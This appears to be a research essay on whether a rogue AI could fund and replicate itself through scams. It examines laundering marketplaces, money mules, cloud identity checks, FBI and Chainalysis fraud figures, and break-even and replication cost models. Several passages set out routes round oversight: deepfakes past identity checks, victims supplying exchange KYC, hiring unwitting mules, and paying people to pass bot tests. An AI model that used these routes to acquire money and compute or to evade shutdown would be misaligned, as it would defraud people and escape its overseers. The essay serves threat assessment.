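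The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that scams run by groups based in Southeast Asia cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026). After raids on the big compounds, the scammers moved into villas and other smaller properties. A UNODC analyst told reporters that the compounds "were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped."

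A rogue AI would therefore probably find a launderer, even if last year's marketplace had closed. Keeping its money would be harder. A gang that loses a wallet can draw on its other reserves, but an AI that had just begun to fund itself might have only one wallet, and losing it could leave the AI unable to pay for its servers.

### Which of these jobs need a person

The table separates the work that software could do from what it would still have to get from someone else.

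| Task | Work that software could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a bank transfer | Watch the account and send instructions | An account in the name of a person or company |
| Set up a shell company | Fill in the forms | A named owner, and a bank that accepts the company |
| Move money between mules' accounts | Plan the transfers | Account holders who respond quickly |
| Collect or deliver cash | Arrange the meeting | Someone who turns up |
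| Receive cryptocurrency | All of it | Nobody, although some coins can be frozen |
| Swap one cryptocurrency for another | All of it, where the service is automated | A service that will take the coins |
| Turn cryptocurrency into bank money | Place the order | A verified exchange account or a willing broker |
| Hire a launderer | Find the seller, negotiate and pay | A seller who won't keep the money |

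The timing of transactions is some evidence for this division. Chainalysis found that Black U services cleared their largest transfers in 1.6 minutes on average in late 2025. Several let customers make swaps without dealing with staff. Timing was much less consistent for mules and account brokers, because they depend on people making transfers by hand from their own accounts. If software could easily replace those people, launderers would have a strong reason to use it, since delay gives banks time to freeze the money.

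However, the legal identity presented to open an account can be someone else's. The fraudsters with the lost Hong Kong identity cards used deepfakes to get past some facial-recognition checks. An AI might open accounts in the same way, using documents bought on a marketplace. It would then have to keep each account open once money started passing through it, and a deepfake made for the sign-up check wouldn't help with that.

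Victims can also unknowingly supply the identity that an exchange requires. In romance-baiting scams, they often buy cryptocurrency themselves and send it to what they think is an investment platform. If they buy it from an exchange that checks identities, the thief doesn't have to pass the check. An AI agent running such a scam could receive the money without a mule or a bank account of its own. The stolen funds would still be traceable, but the discount on Black U suggests that buyers will accept such funds at a lower price.

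This makes cryptocurrency scams much better evidence that an AI could fund itself than thefts like the one from Arup, where the money went to five bank accounts. The size of a loss matters little here, because a $5,000 payment to a wallet the agent controls may be more useful to it than $5 million in a Hong Kong bank account that it can't open, withdraw from or explain.

### People who work for software

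If an AI did need people, it could try to hire them. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where AI agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. They suggest that a self-funding agent could use human contractors for crimes, and give the hypothetical example of one recruiting people to distribute drugs. They don't describe any agent that has hired a money launderer.

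Criminal recruiters already do much of their hiring through advertisements and chat. According to Chainalysis, recruiters advertising for people to rent out their accounts warn that the recruits will bear all the legal consequences and losses if the authorities step in. Someone who answers such an advertisement may know that the money comes from crime but not who is sending it, and a recruit who thinks the job is honest would know even less. In either case, an AI could be the employer without the recruit finding out.

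An AI that pays money mules has human partners, even if none of them controls it or knows what it is, so the idea that a rogue AI could fund itself "without human partners" needs qualifying. Mules can steal from the AI, raise their prices, get arrested or talk to the police. An investigator who has never heard of the AI could cut off its income by closing the mules' accounts, as in any other fraud.

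But the same point weakens the objection that people, not software, moved the money in past scams. Scammers hired some of those people as contractors through a marketplace, so an AI that had to hire them would be doing what scam bosses already do. The AI would, however, lack a boss's standing among other criminals. It couldn't credibly threaten a mule who ran off with the money, or ask an old friend to recommend a reliable broker.

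Escrow makes up for some of this. Guarantee marketplaces let buyers and sellers who don't trust each other do business, and an anonymous AI would be an unusually distrusted buyer. We don't know whether sellers would deal with one for long. They already accept customers they know only from messages and payments, but they might think a customer who never met anyone and had no friends in the business was a police officer, or was safe to rob.

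### Paying for models and machines

Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency, because an agent has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account. Any person or program that has a wallet's cryptographic keys can spend from it. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable such a wallet "at the protocol level", meaning through the rules of the blockchain.

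That is true of the wallet, but the coins in it are less secure. The Xinbi seizure depended on Tether, the company that issues the stablecoin the marketplace took as payment. Tether can freeze its coins in anyone's wallet. Xinbi complained to its users about "arbitrary freezing" and said it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, but the US government still took Prince Group's billions in bitcoin, even though the group's chairman held the keys to the wallets.

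An agent with money in a wallet could buy access to a model that somebody else runs, paying by the amount of text processed. Qu and colleagues name two services that accept cryptocurrency for this, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. The agent could also rent machines and install its own software on them, and they say a growing number of cloud services take cryptocurrency for that too. They also mention two payment systems, x402 and Google's AP2, as examples of how software could pay without a person approving each purchase. These systems have obvious legitimate uses, such as letting a customer's agent pay for a data service.

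Buying access to a model is much cheaper to start than running one, since the agent needs only a small server to store its instructions and send requests. But the agent then depends on a company that can read those requests and refuse to answer them. To run copies of itself, an AI would need its own weights and machines powerful enough to run them. A service that accepts cryptocurrency for model access is therefore weak evidence that an AI could buy the hardware it needs to survive.

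Large cloud providers usually ask new customers for a payment card, so they rely partly on checks the card issuer has already made. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. The proposal was a response to foreign hackers renting American servers. The rule would have covered a rogue AI only if the AI posed as a foreign customer, and it could have tried to pose as an American one instead.

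Stricter checks would have the same weakness that banks face with money mules: a real person can open an account for someone else. An AI could pay somebody to rent servers and hand over the login details. Checks might still work better here than in banking, because a cloud provider that spots a suspicious customer after a month can still switch the machines off, while a bank usually can't recover money that a mule has already moved on. The person who opened the account may also reveal the employer's messages and payment address.

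Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how automated customers acquire machines, and adding tests in sensitive places to distinguish people from software. Each provider would see only its own customers, so someone would have to watch for copies of an agent spreading across several providers. An agent could also get past the tests by paying a person to take them.

Qu and colleagues conclude that control by cloud companies and governments would make self-funding agents rarer but not impossible. That seems right, because an agent needs only a few sellers who don't check who their customers are. But running many copies of a large model takes a lot of specialised hardware, and Qu and colleagues don't estimate how much of it such sellers have. If those sellers have only a little, an agent with plenty of stolen money could still be unable to buy enough computing power to run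 many copies.

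## How much reported fraud can be attributed to AI

A rogue AI would need a lot of money to rent hardware, so it matters how much AI-enabled fraud brings in. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, contains the bureau's first count of complaints that refer to AI. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from victims of online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2 per cent) referred to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of the total).

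The FBI's 4.3 per cent figure covers losses in complaints that mention AI. It cannot be used to calculate the losses in scams that used AI, or the losses that would not have happened without AI.

### How a complaint comes to count

The FBI uses "AI related" as a descriptor, a tag added to a complaint alongside its crime type. The tag means only that the reported information refers to AI. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type and an adjusted loss, but the definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the scammer used AI. The complaint's entire loss is counted even if the scammer used AI only to translate one message.

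The count leaves out victims who didn't notice the AI. Someone chatting online can't see that the other person is pasting in replies from ChatGPT, and nobody reports a convincing voice clone as a clone. All 34 of the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to operations like theirs. Yet complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of all investment scam losses. Unless those 34 insiders were very unusual, scammers used AI on many victims who never mentioned it.

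The count also includes complaints about scams in which AI may have played no part. For example, a man who lost his savings on a fake platform promising profits from an "AI trading bot" might mention AI in his complaint, even though the bot never existed and a person may have typed every message. Another victim might mention having asked a chatbot whether the offer was genuine. Victims can also mistake a real voice for a cloned one. When Lavan and colleagues mixed real recordings with voice clones, listeners judged 38 per cent of the real recordings to be artificial. Some of the complaints aren't about fraud, including 763 about harassment or stalking.

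Press coverage soon dropped these distinctions. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The $893 million very probably underestimates the losses in scams that used AI, but it could overestimate the losses that AI caused, because many of those victims might have paid anyway.

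### Mostly investment scams

Mentions of AI in the FBI figures seem to be a poor guide to its use, because they are not most common in the crimes where voice clones, deepfakes and chatbots help the most.

| Crime type | All losses | Losses in complaints that refer to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
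| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

Investment scams are at the top of the table, while impersonation of chief executives and officials is near the bottom, even though it is an obvious use for a deepfake. One likely reason is that scammers make fake videos of celebrities recommending investments, which the FBI describes and which victims may later recognise as fake. Another may be that some scammers pretend to sell AI because it attracts investors. The FBI's figures don't separate scams that used AI from scams that only used the word to attract victims. Investment scams account for 71 per cent of the $893 million, so if a large part of that share came from the second kind, the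 total attributable to AI would be much smaller.

The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The types add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the losses. That leaves 8,868 complaints without a type, even though the FBI says the AI tag becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type.

The average complaint that refers to AI involved a loss of about $40,000, against $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the gap comes from the mix of crimes, so it is weak evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative. Investment scams make up 19 per cent of the complaints that refer to AI but only 7 per cent of all complaints, and their victims lose far more than other victims whether or not the complaint mentions AI. The average investment loss was about $145,000 where the complaint referred to AI and $118,500 overall. For all other complaints, the averages were about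 $14,500 and $13,100.

If every complaint that refers to AI had involved the average loss for its group, the mean would still have been about $33,600. The mix of crimes therefore explains roughly two-thirds of the gap. AI might explain the rest, but people who lost more might also write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

### Do scams that buy AI earn 4.5 times as much?

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, can see some of what scammers buy, so it doesn't have to rely on what victims noticed. Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads the company's work on cyber threats, gave its figures to a US Senate committee in January (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026).

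| Measure | Scams linked to AI vendors | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per operation (mean) | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Revenue per day (median) | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day (mean) | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

A scam counts as linked if the blockchain shows payments from it to sellers of face-swapping software, deepfake tools or language models, many of them Chinese vendors on Telegram. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. A gang that pays for ChatGPT with a bank card is therefore counted among the "other scams". If AI does raise revenue, this misclassification makes the revenue gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

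However, large gangs probably buy more of everything, which makes the gap look bigger. A gang that takes in $3 million can afford face-swapping software and has enough victims to make it worthwhile, so its revenue may have led to the purchase rather than resulted from it.

Other figures in the same testimony support this suspicion. Scams that use phishing kits, ready-made packages for setting up fake websites, are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A small-time scammer could not multiply their income by 238 just by buying accounts, so these purchases are mostly a sign of a big operation, and payments to AI vendors probably are too. Chainalysis also sells fraud-prevention software, so it benefits if people find the figures alarming.

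The table is harder to interpret because it mixes means with medians. At the median daily rate, a scam linked to an AI vendor would need 661 days to collect the mean total of $3.2 million, and one without a link would need almost four years to collect its mean of $719,000. Most scams are unlikely to last that long. A few very large operations probably raise both means, in which case the typical linked scam earns much less than $3.2 million.

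Even if AI did cause the difference, the figures wouldn't show how. A scam's revenue is the product of three things:

revenue = people contacted × share who pay × amount each payer sends

Scammers can take in more money by contacting more people or by persuading them better, which raises the share who pay or the amount they send. Chainalysis counts transfers, which don't separate these effects. Nine times as many transfers could mean nine times as many victims, or the same number of victims each paying nine times as often. If there were more victims, the gang could have contacted more people or convinced a larger share of those it contacted.

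Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the linked scams and $133 for the others. This hints that the linked scams receive more payments rather than larger ones, but the comparison is rough because the revenue figure is a median and the transfer figure is a mean. Burns Koven infers from the extra transfers that the linked scams reach more people, and from the extra money that they are more persuasive. The inference about reach is better supported, since scam workers describe using AI largely to handle more chats in more languages.

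Chainalysis compared different operations and didn't follow any one of them before and after it bought AI. Its numbers therefore don't show "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them", which is how The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets them.

The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, attributes a 1,400 per cent surge in cases and $14 billion in losses to AI-enabled impersonation. But the $14 billion was Chainalysis's total for all the cryptocurrency scams it had identified in 2025, with or without AI, and the 1,400 per cent was the growth in impersonation scams of every kind. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view.

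### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help raise Americans' annual losses from fraud from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Auto Finance News reported both amounts as losses "tied to gen AI", while Quartz treated them as total American banking losses from fraud.

The $12.3 billion can't be losses from AI, because it is nearly all of the $12.5 billion in internet crime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2023. AI CERTs, which promotes training certificates in AI, describes Deloitte's method in a way that fits this explanation. It says that Deloitte took 26 of the FBI's complaint types, scored each for how much generative AI might worsen it, and ran simulations to produce three scenarios, of which $40 billion was the most aggressive. AI CERTs is a weak source, but if it is right, the $40 billion is a pessimistic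 forecast for nearly all reported internet crime, and it accounts for AI through Deloitte's risk scores rather than a count of cases.

As a forecast of the total, it has done rather well so far. Deloitte assumed growth of 32 per cent a year, which gives $21.4 billion for 2025, close to the $20.9 billion that victims reported. (At exactly that rate, the total for 2027 would be about $37 billion.)

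Losses were already rising quickly before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the good fit isn't evidence that AI caused the growth. According to the FBI, losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, increases of 64 and 49 per cent. In the three years since, they have grown by 21, 33 and 26 per cent. The slowdown doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have inflated the earlier growth. But extending the trend from 2021 to 2023 gives about $41 billion for 2027, without any assumption about generative AI.

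A later forecast by Deloitte covers "authorized push payment" fraud, in which thieves trick victims into sending the money themselves. It is based on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and includes only the 20 types of fraud most open to it. In the baseline scenario, losses rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16 per cent a year, half the rate in the earlier forecast. The two forecasts are compatible because they cover different frauds, and one is a baseline while the other is apparently a worst case. Only the larger figure, from the earlier forecast, is commonly used to describe AI fraud.

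### Multiplying by seven

Most victims never report a scam, so the FBI's total is certainly too low as a measure of all online fraud. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to correct for this by multiplying reported losses by 7.1. The multiplier is based on a 2017 US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults, which found that 14 per cent of financial fraud victims told the police. In a July update, the federation applied the multiplier to the FBI's figures for 2025 and estimated true losses of $148.2 billion from all online crime, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled crime.

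The 14 per cent figure is the share of victims who report, not the share of losses reported, so using it to scale up reported losses can overstate the total. Suppose that 90 people lose $500 each and 10 people lose $50,000 each, and that 9 of the first group and 5 of the second report it. Then 14 per cent of the victims have reported, but their losses come to $254,500 out of a total of $545,000. The right multiplier is 2.1. Using 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14) gives $1.8 million, more than three times the actual total.

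The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people may report large losses more often than small ones. It still uses the 14 per cent reporting rate because there is no established national figure for the share of lost dollars that is reported, and it calls its result a floor. But it also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 26 per cent of people who had lost money to an online scam told the police. At that rate, total losses in 2025 would be about $80 billion, a little over half the federation's floor.

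Complaints to the FBI's centre also undercount victims, because someone who reports a fraud to the local police may never file one. The centre's director estimated in 2018 that it heard from only 10 to 12 per cent of victims.

Older Americans reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. The FTC estimated that their true losses were between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. Losses of more than $100,000 made up about 68 per cent of the reported total, so an estimate depends heavily on how many of these large losses go unreported.

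Multiplying the AI figure by seven to account for unreported fraud assumes that victims who stayed silent would have mentioned AI as often as those who complained. It doesn't correct for people who complained without noticing the AI, and it also multiplies the cases in which the AI was a fictitious trading bot. The Consumer Federation of America lists several reporting rates from other surveys, which differ partly because the surveys asked about reporting to different authorities. Applied to the FBI's $893 million, these rates would give totals from $2.1 billion, at the highest rate of 43 per cent, to $34 billion, at the lowest rate of 2.6 per cent.

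In a press release about the update, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) said that AI-enabled fraud had "added another $6.3 billion". This counts the money twice, because the $148.2 billion already includes it.

### Measuring what AI adds

A sound estimate would need two numbers. One is the share of losses that comes from scams using AI, s. The other is the ratio between what those scams took and what they would have taken without AI, r. The share of all losses that AI added is then

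s × (1 − 1/r)

If the FBI's 4.3 per cent were the true share of losses from scams using AI, and Chainalysis's 4.5 were the true ratio of those scams' takings with AI to their takings without it, AI would have added 3.3 per cent of reported losses in 2025, or about $700 million. If the share were 80 per cent and AI raised takings by only a tenth, it would have added 7.3 per cent, or $1.5 billion. With a share of 80 per cent and a ratio of 4.5, it would have added $13 billion. Nobody knows the share or the ratio well enough to choose between these estimates.

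The share s is the easier estimate to improve. Investigators could take a random sample of complaints and check chat logs, seized phones and payment records to see what tools the scammers used. They could record separately whether AI was part of the sales pitch, whether the victim only suspected its use, and whether there was evidence that the scammers used it. AI companies' records of banned accounts would also help, but they cover only each company's own models. Repeating the sampling each year would show trends better than comparing the FBI's annual counts, which could rise just because more people suspect AI.

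To estimate r, researchers would have to compare similar gangs with and without AI, or the same gang at different times. Chainalysis could compare each operation's takings before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, using operations of the same size that made no such payment as a control group. Even this comparison could be misleading if gangs tend to buy AI when they are already expanding.

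A sudden loss of access would provide better evidence, because the gangs wouldn't have chosen the timing. If an AI company closed the accounts of many gangs at once, and their takings fell while those of other gangs didn't, the loss of AI would probably be the reason. If their takings didn't fall, the gangs might have switched to another model. Researchers would also have to allow for competition between gangs, because total losses stay the same when one gang uses AI to defraud someone whom another gang would have defrauded a week later.

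Even an accurate value of r wouldn't show how much of the work AI had taken over, which matters more for judging whether a rogue AI could acquire resources on its own. If a gang replaces its translators with ChatGPT and takes no more money than before, r is 1. But a cloned voice might double a gang's takings while people still do everything else.

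## What an AI would need to earn, and what fraud yields

Nobody knows how much of a gang's takings are due to AI, but the takings can still be compared with the cost of running an AI. This comparison generously assumes that an AI alone could earn as much as a gang does with all its staff. Even so, whether the takings would cover the cost depends heavily on how much the AI is trying to run, because a single agent might cost $30 a day and a thousand servers about $500,000 a day.

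### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right-hand side is what it spends in the same period. C_inf is the cost of running the model, C_tool is the cost of outside tools and services, C_cloud is the cost of rented servers and storage, and C_tx is the transaction fees on cryptocurrency payments. C_retry is the money spent on failed attempts.

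C_tool for an agent living on fraud would include phone numbers, advertising, and social media accounts. The agent would also spend much more on failed attempts than an honest freelancer does, because nearly everyone it contacted would pay nothing.

The revenue side needs a correction too, since a fraudster can't spend everything that victims send. If victims send G, banks and police claw back a share x of it, and laundering costs a share l of the rest, then

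E[R] = E[G] × (1 − x) × (1 − l)

Criminals sell stolen cryptocurrency at a discount that suggests l is about 0.15 when victims pay in cryptocurrency. Bank transfers probably cost more to launder.

There is no good figure for x. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, can alert a bank to a fraudulent transfer so that the bank freezes the money, but only if the report meets certain criteria. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* (2026) reports that US authorities worked to seize more than $15 billion in scam proceeds in 2025, which is more than the $14 billion that Chainalysis had traced to cryptocurrency scams that year. These totals are a poor guide to the risk to an ordinary payment, because nearly all of the $15 billion was probably the Prince Group's bitcoin. If x is 0.2, which is only a guess, the agent keeps 68 cents of every dollar that victims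 send (0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68).

### Four levels of independence

Breaking even takes an agent only to the second of the four levels that Qu and colleagues describe.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using accounts and machines that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the process or cancels its passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | Whoever controls its server or account shuts it down |
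| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them, and resume work there | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own methods and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones | No single company or government could |

The step to level 3 depends on the persistence condition, λ_spawn > λ_takedown. Qu and colleagues don't connect this condition to the first one, but money links them, because every new copy costs something to start. Suppose each copy earns a surplus of g dollars a day after its own costs, lasts T days on average, and needs K dollars to start another. Over its life, it can pay for g × T / K new copies. The population can grow only if that number is above one, so

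g × T > K

A very profitable agent could therefore survive even if defenders took down its copies quickly. An agent that only broke even would have no surplus to replace lost copies, so it would die out however slow the defenders were.

### Three budgets

The cheapest option is one agent that buys access to someone else's model. Qu and colleagues cite the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $24 a day. Another $6 a day might cover a small server and a few phone numbers, bringing the total to $30 a day, or about $11,000 a year. This estimate is optimistic, since a stronger model would probably cost more, and Qu and colleagues warn that some agent software uses a lot of paid tokens.

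The yields are Burns Koven's figures for the median daily takings of cryptocurrency scams. Scams without a visible link to AI vendors took $518 and those with one took $4,838, though AI may explain little of the gap. Before any losses, $518 would pay for 17 agents at $30 a day, and $4,838 would pay for 161. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the average payment to a cryptocurrency scam in 2025 was $2,764. The agent would keep about $1,880 of that, enough to cover its costs for two months.

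An AI that wanted to run its own weights would need better hardware. A typical server for this has eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model with several hundred billion parameters if its weights are stored compactly. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the server costs 8 × 24 × $2.50 = $480 a day, or about $175,000 a year. The lower yield would cover one server and the higher yield ten, with $38 a day left over in each case.

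Actual rental prices can erase that margin. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals in mid-October averaged $2.74 per GPU-hour, in an index that gives more weight to busier sellers, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a server costs $526 a day, slightly more than the lower yield. If the AI keeps only 68 per cent of what victims send, the lower yield falls to $352 a day, which wouldn't cover a server at any price above about $1.83. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, does list H100s below that price, from $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their machines.

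A thousand such servers would cost $480,000 a day at $2.50 per GPU-hour, or $175 million a year. Paying for them would take the income of 99 scams at the higher yield or 927 at the lower one, rising to 146 and about 1,360 after losses.

Corporate fraud brings in much larger amounts. IC3 received reports of $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. The table shows what the Arup theft and two small shares of that total would buy for a year, assuming GPUs cost $2.50 an hour and the paid agent costs $30 a day.

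| Source of money | Amount | GPUs | Eight-GPU servers | Servers after losses | Or agents on a paid model, before losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup theft | $25.6 million | 1,170 | 146 | 99 | 2,340 |
| 0.1% of business email compromise | $3 million | 137 | 17 | 12 | 274 |
| 1% of business email compromise | $30 million | 1,370 | 171 | 116 | 2,740 |

The "after losses" column is probably too favourable here, because this money usually arrives by bank transfer, which banks can sometimes recall. Even without losses, the Arup money would keep a thousand servers running for only 53 days. Running them for a full year would take about 6 per cent of all the money reported to the FBI as stolen through business email compromise, or nearly 9 per cent after losses. No single gang is known to have taken such a large share, although the three men charged in November 2026 allegedly took $129 million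 in a scheme that began in 2024.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts with the higher yield of $4,838 a day, which covers ten servers at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | What the income covers |
|---|---|
| None | 10 servers |
| Laundering costs 20% | 8 servers |
| Banks and police recover half the money | 5 servers |
| GPUs cost $2.74 an hour, the price of completed rentals | 9 servers |
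| GPUs cost $3.53 an hour, the median advertised price | 7 servers |
| GPUs cost $5.97 an hour, Amazon's price for reserved blocks | 4 servers |
| The AI earns a tenth as much as the gangs | 1 server |
| The AI buys access to a model at $30 a day | 161 agents |

Laundering fees hardly matter. Rental prices matter more, and they vary more than the table suggests. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports on-demand prices from about $2 to $12 an hour, with the most expensive eight-GPU servers at the big cloud companies. At $12.29, the highest price it lists, $4,838 would cover two servers. An AI would presumably rent from the cheapest sellers, who may also ask fewer questions, but a seller who knew that a customer couldn't pass an identity check elsewhere might charge extra.

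The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, which lowered the daily cost of a server from $1,271 to $538. That made a server much easier for a criminal or an AI to afford, but this 2.4-fold change in price is smaller than the ninefold difference between the two Chainalysis yields.

The most important unknown is how much an AI would earn without a gang. The Chainalysis yields include the work of recruiters, closers and launderers, and they cover only scams that took at least some money. Burns Koven also reports that since about 2022, romance-baiting scams have taken noticeably less money during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, and treats this as a sign of where the gangs are based. The dip also suggests that the gangs' income still depends on people working, though it could come from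 launderers taking the week off rather than the people who chat with victims. If an AI earned a tenth as much as a gang that buys AI tools, its income would again cover roughly one server. If it couldn't get any victims to pay, fraud wouldn't cover even cheap hardware.

Whether the AI holds its own weights matters almost as much. A server costs $480 a day, as much as 16 agents running on bought access at $30 each, so an AI running only one scam would spend far less by buying access. But a server can process several requests together, and if one server could support 100 agents, each would cost $4.80 a day. An AI with its own weights could then run scams more cheaply than one that bought access, provided it could find enough victims to keep the server busy.

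An AI that can't access its own weights can't fully copy itself, however much it earns. It could copy its instructions and memory and connect them to the same paid model, or to a model that anyone can download. With a downloaded model, it would no longer depend on the company that sells access, but the new agent would be a different model using the original's instructions and memory.

### Survival

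Fraud could plausibly cover the cost of running one agent on a paid model. At $30 a day, the agent would need one average fraud payment every two months. A population of honest agents might cover its costs too. Qu and colleagues mention a blogging agent that earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day.

Covering costs on average doesn't guarantee survival, because an agent can run out of money while it waits for a payment. Suppose payments worth $1,880 after losses arrive at random, once every 63 days on average, so that the agent exactly breaks even. If it starts with enough money for 63 days, the chance that no payment arrives in that time is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. If payments come twice as often, the chance falls to e⁻², or about 14 per cent. A small gang has the same problem, but its members can borrow from friends or find other work.

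An agent could reduce the risk of running out of money by keeping reserves or spending less when money is short. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needn't be profitable all the time, and an agent that pays by use can send fewer messages in a bad month. An AI on a rented server has less room to cut back, since the rent is the same whether or not anyone replies. It could save its weights somewhere cheap and shut the server down, but it would need something else to restart it when money arrived.

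I think an agent that could reliably get even a few strangers to pay into a wallet it controlled could therefore earn enough to survive at this scale. It is doubtful whether it could do so while a model provider was able to read its messages and close its account.

### Growth

Growing to a thousand servers is harder, and how hard depends partly on how far mean revenue exceeds the median. The break-even condition uses the mean, but the two daily yields are medians, and the biggest gangs probably pull the mean well above them. A higher mean doesn't help a single agent much, because it will probably earn something closer to the median. A large population of agents that shares its money is more likely to include one of the rare big successes, and a single theft like Arup's could pay for 146 servers for a year.

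Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide an agent's income among its copies and its developer. Each copy can have its own wallet, all of them can use one wallet that the developer set up, or each can keep a private wallet and pay a kind of tax into a shared one. A shared wallet would let successful copies support the unlucky ones, but anyone who seized it would bankrupt them all. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, and any money the developer takes leaves less for new copies.

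The condition g × T > K gives the time a copy must run to fund another. At the higher yield after losses, a copy on one server earns about $3,290 a day and pays $480 in rent, leaving a surplus of $2,810. If a new copy costs $20,000 to start, including a month's rent in advance, the existing copy has to run for just over seven days. This assumes that money comes in from the first day. If the copy needs six weeks to win trust before anyone pays, it first builds up about $20,000 in rent and has to run for about eight weeks in total. At the lower yield, the surplus is negative, so the population can't grow.

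Copies of an AI would lose less when a server was shut down if they handed over their conversations, since another copy could carry on with the same victims. But the copies would also compete with each other, and the hundredth would probably earn less than the first if they were all buying the same lists of phone numbers. A sudden increase in similar scams would also give banks and platforms more examples to learn from.

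An AI would also need hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026, partly because AI developers had raised so much money to spend on them. Customers who already had machines wouldn't give them up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. Such contracts typically require a quarter of the money up front, which at the March price is about $41,000 for one server or $41 million for a thousand. A rogue AI that paid this and then lost its servers would probably lose the deposit too.

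The shortage seems to have eased since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. A glut would help a rogue AI by lowering rental prices and by giving sellers with idle machines more reason to accept a strange customer, but renting 8,000 GPUs without attracting attention would probably take many sellers and many false customers. Money on the scale of the largest frauds could pay for growth, but I wouldn't infer from this that an AI starting from $30 a day could reach that scale.

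### Competing with the leading developers

Fraud could not pay for a serious attempt to keep up with the companies that build the most capable models. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The Arup theft equals 0.003 per cent of that amount, and all the business email compromise losses reported to the FBI in 2025 equal a third of one per cent. The $895 billion would pay to rent the thousand servers for about 5,100 years.

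Those commitments will be spread over years and cover serving customers as well as developing models, so they aren't the price of one frontier model. A rogue AI with its own weights also wouldn't have to pay for its original training. But even if it took in as much every year as all cybercriminals stole in 2025 from people who reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion, it would need 43 years to match what one company has already promised to spend.

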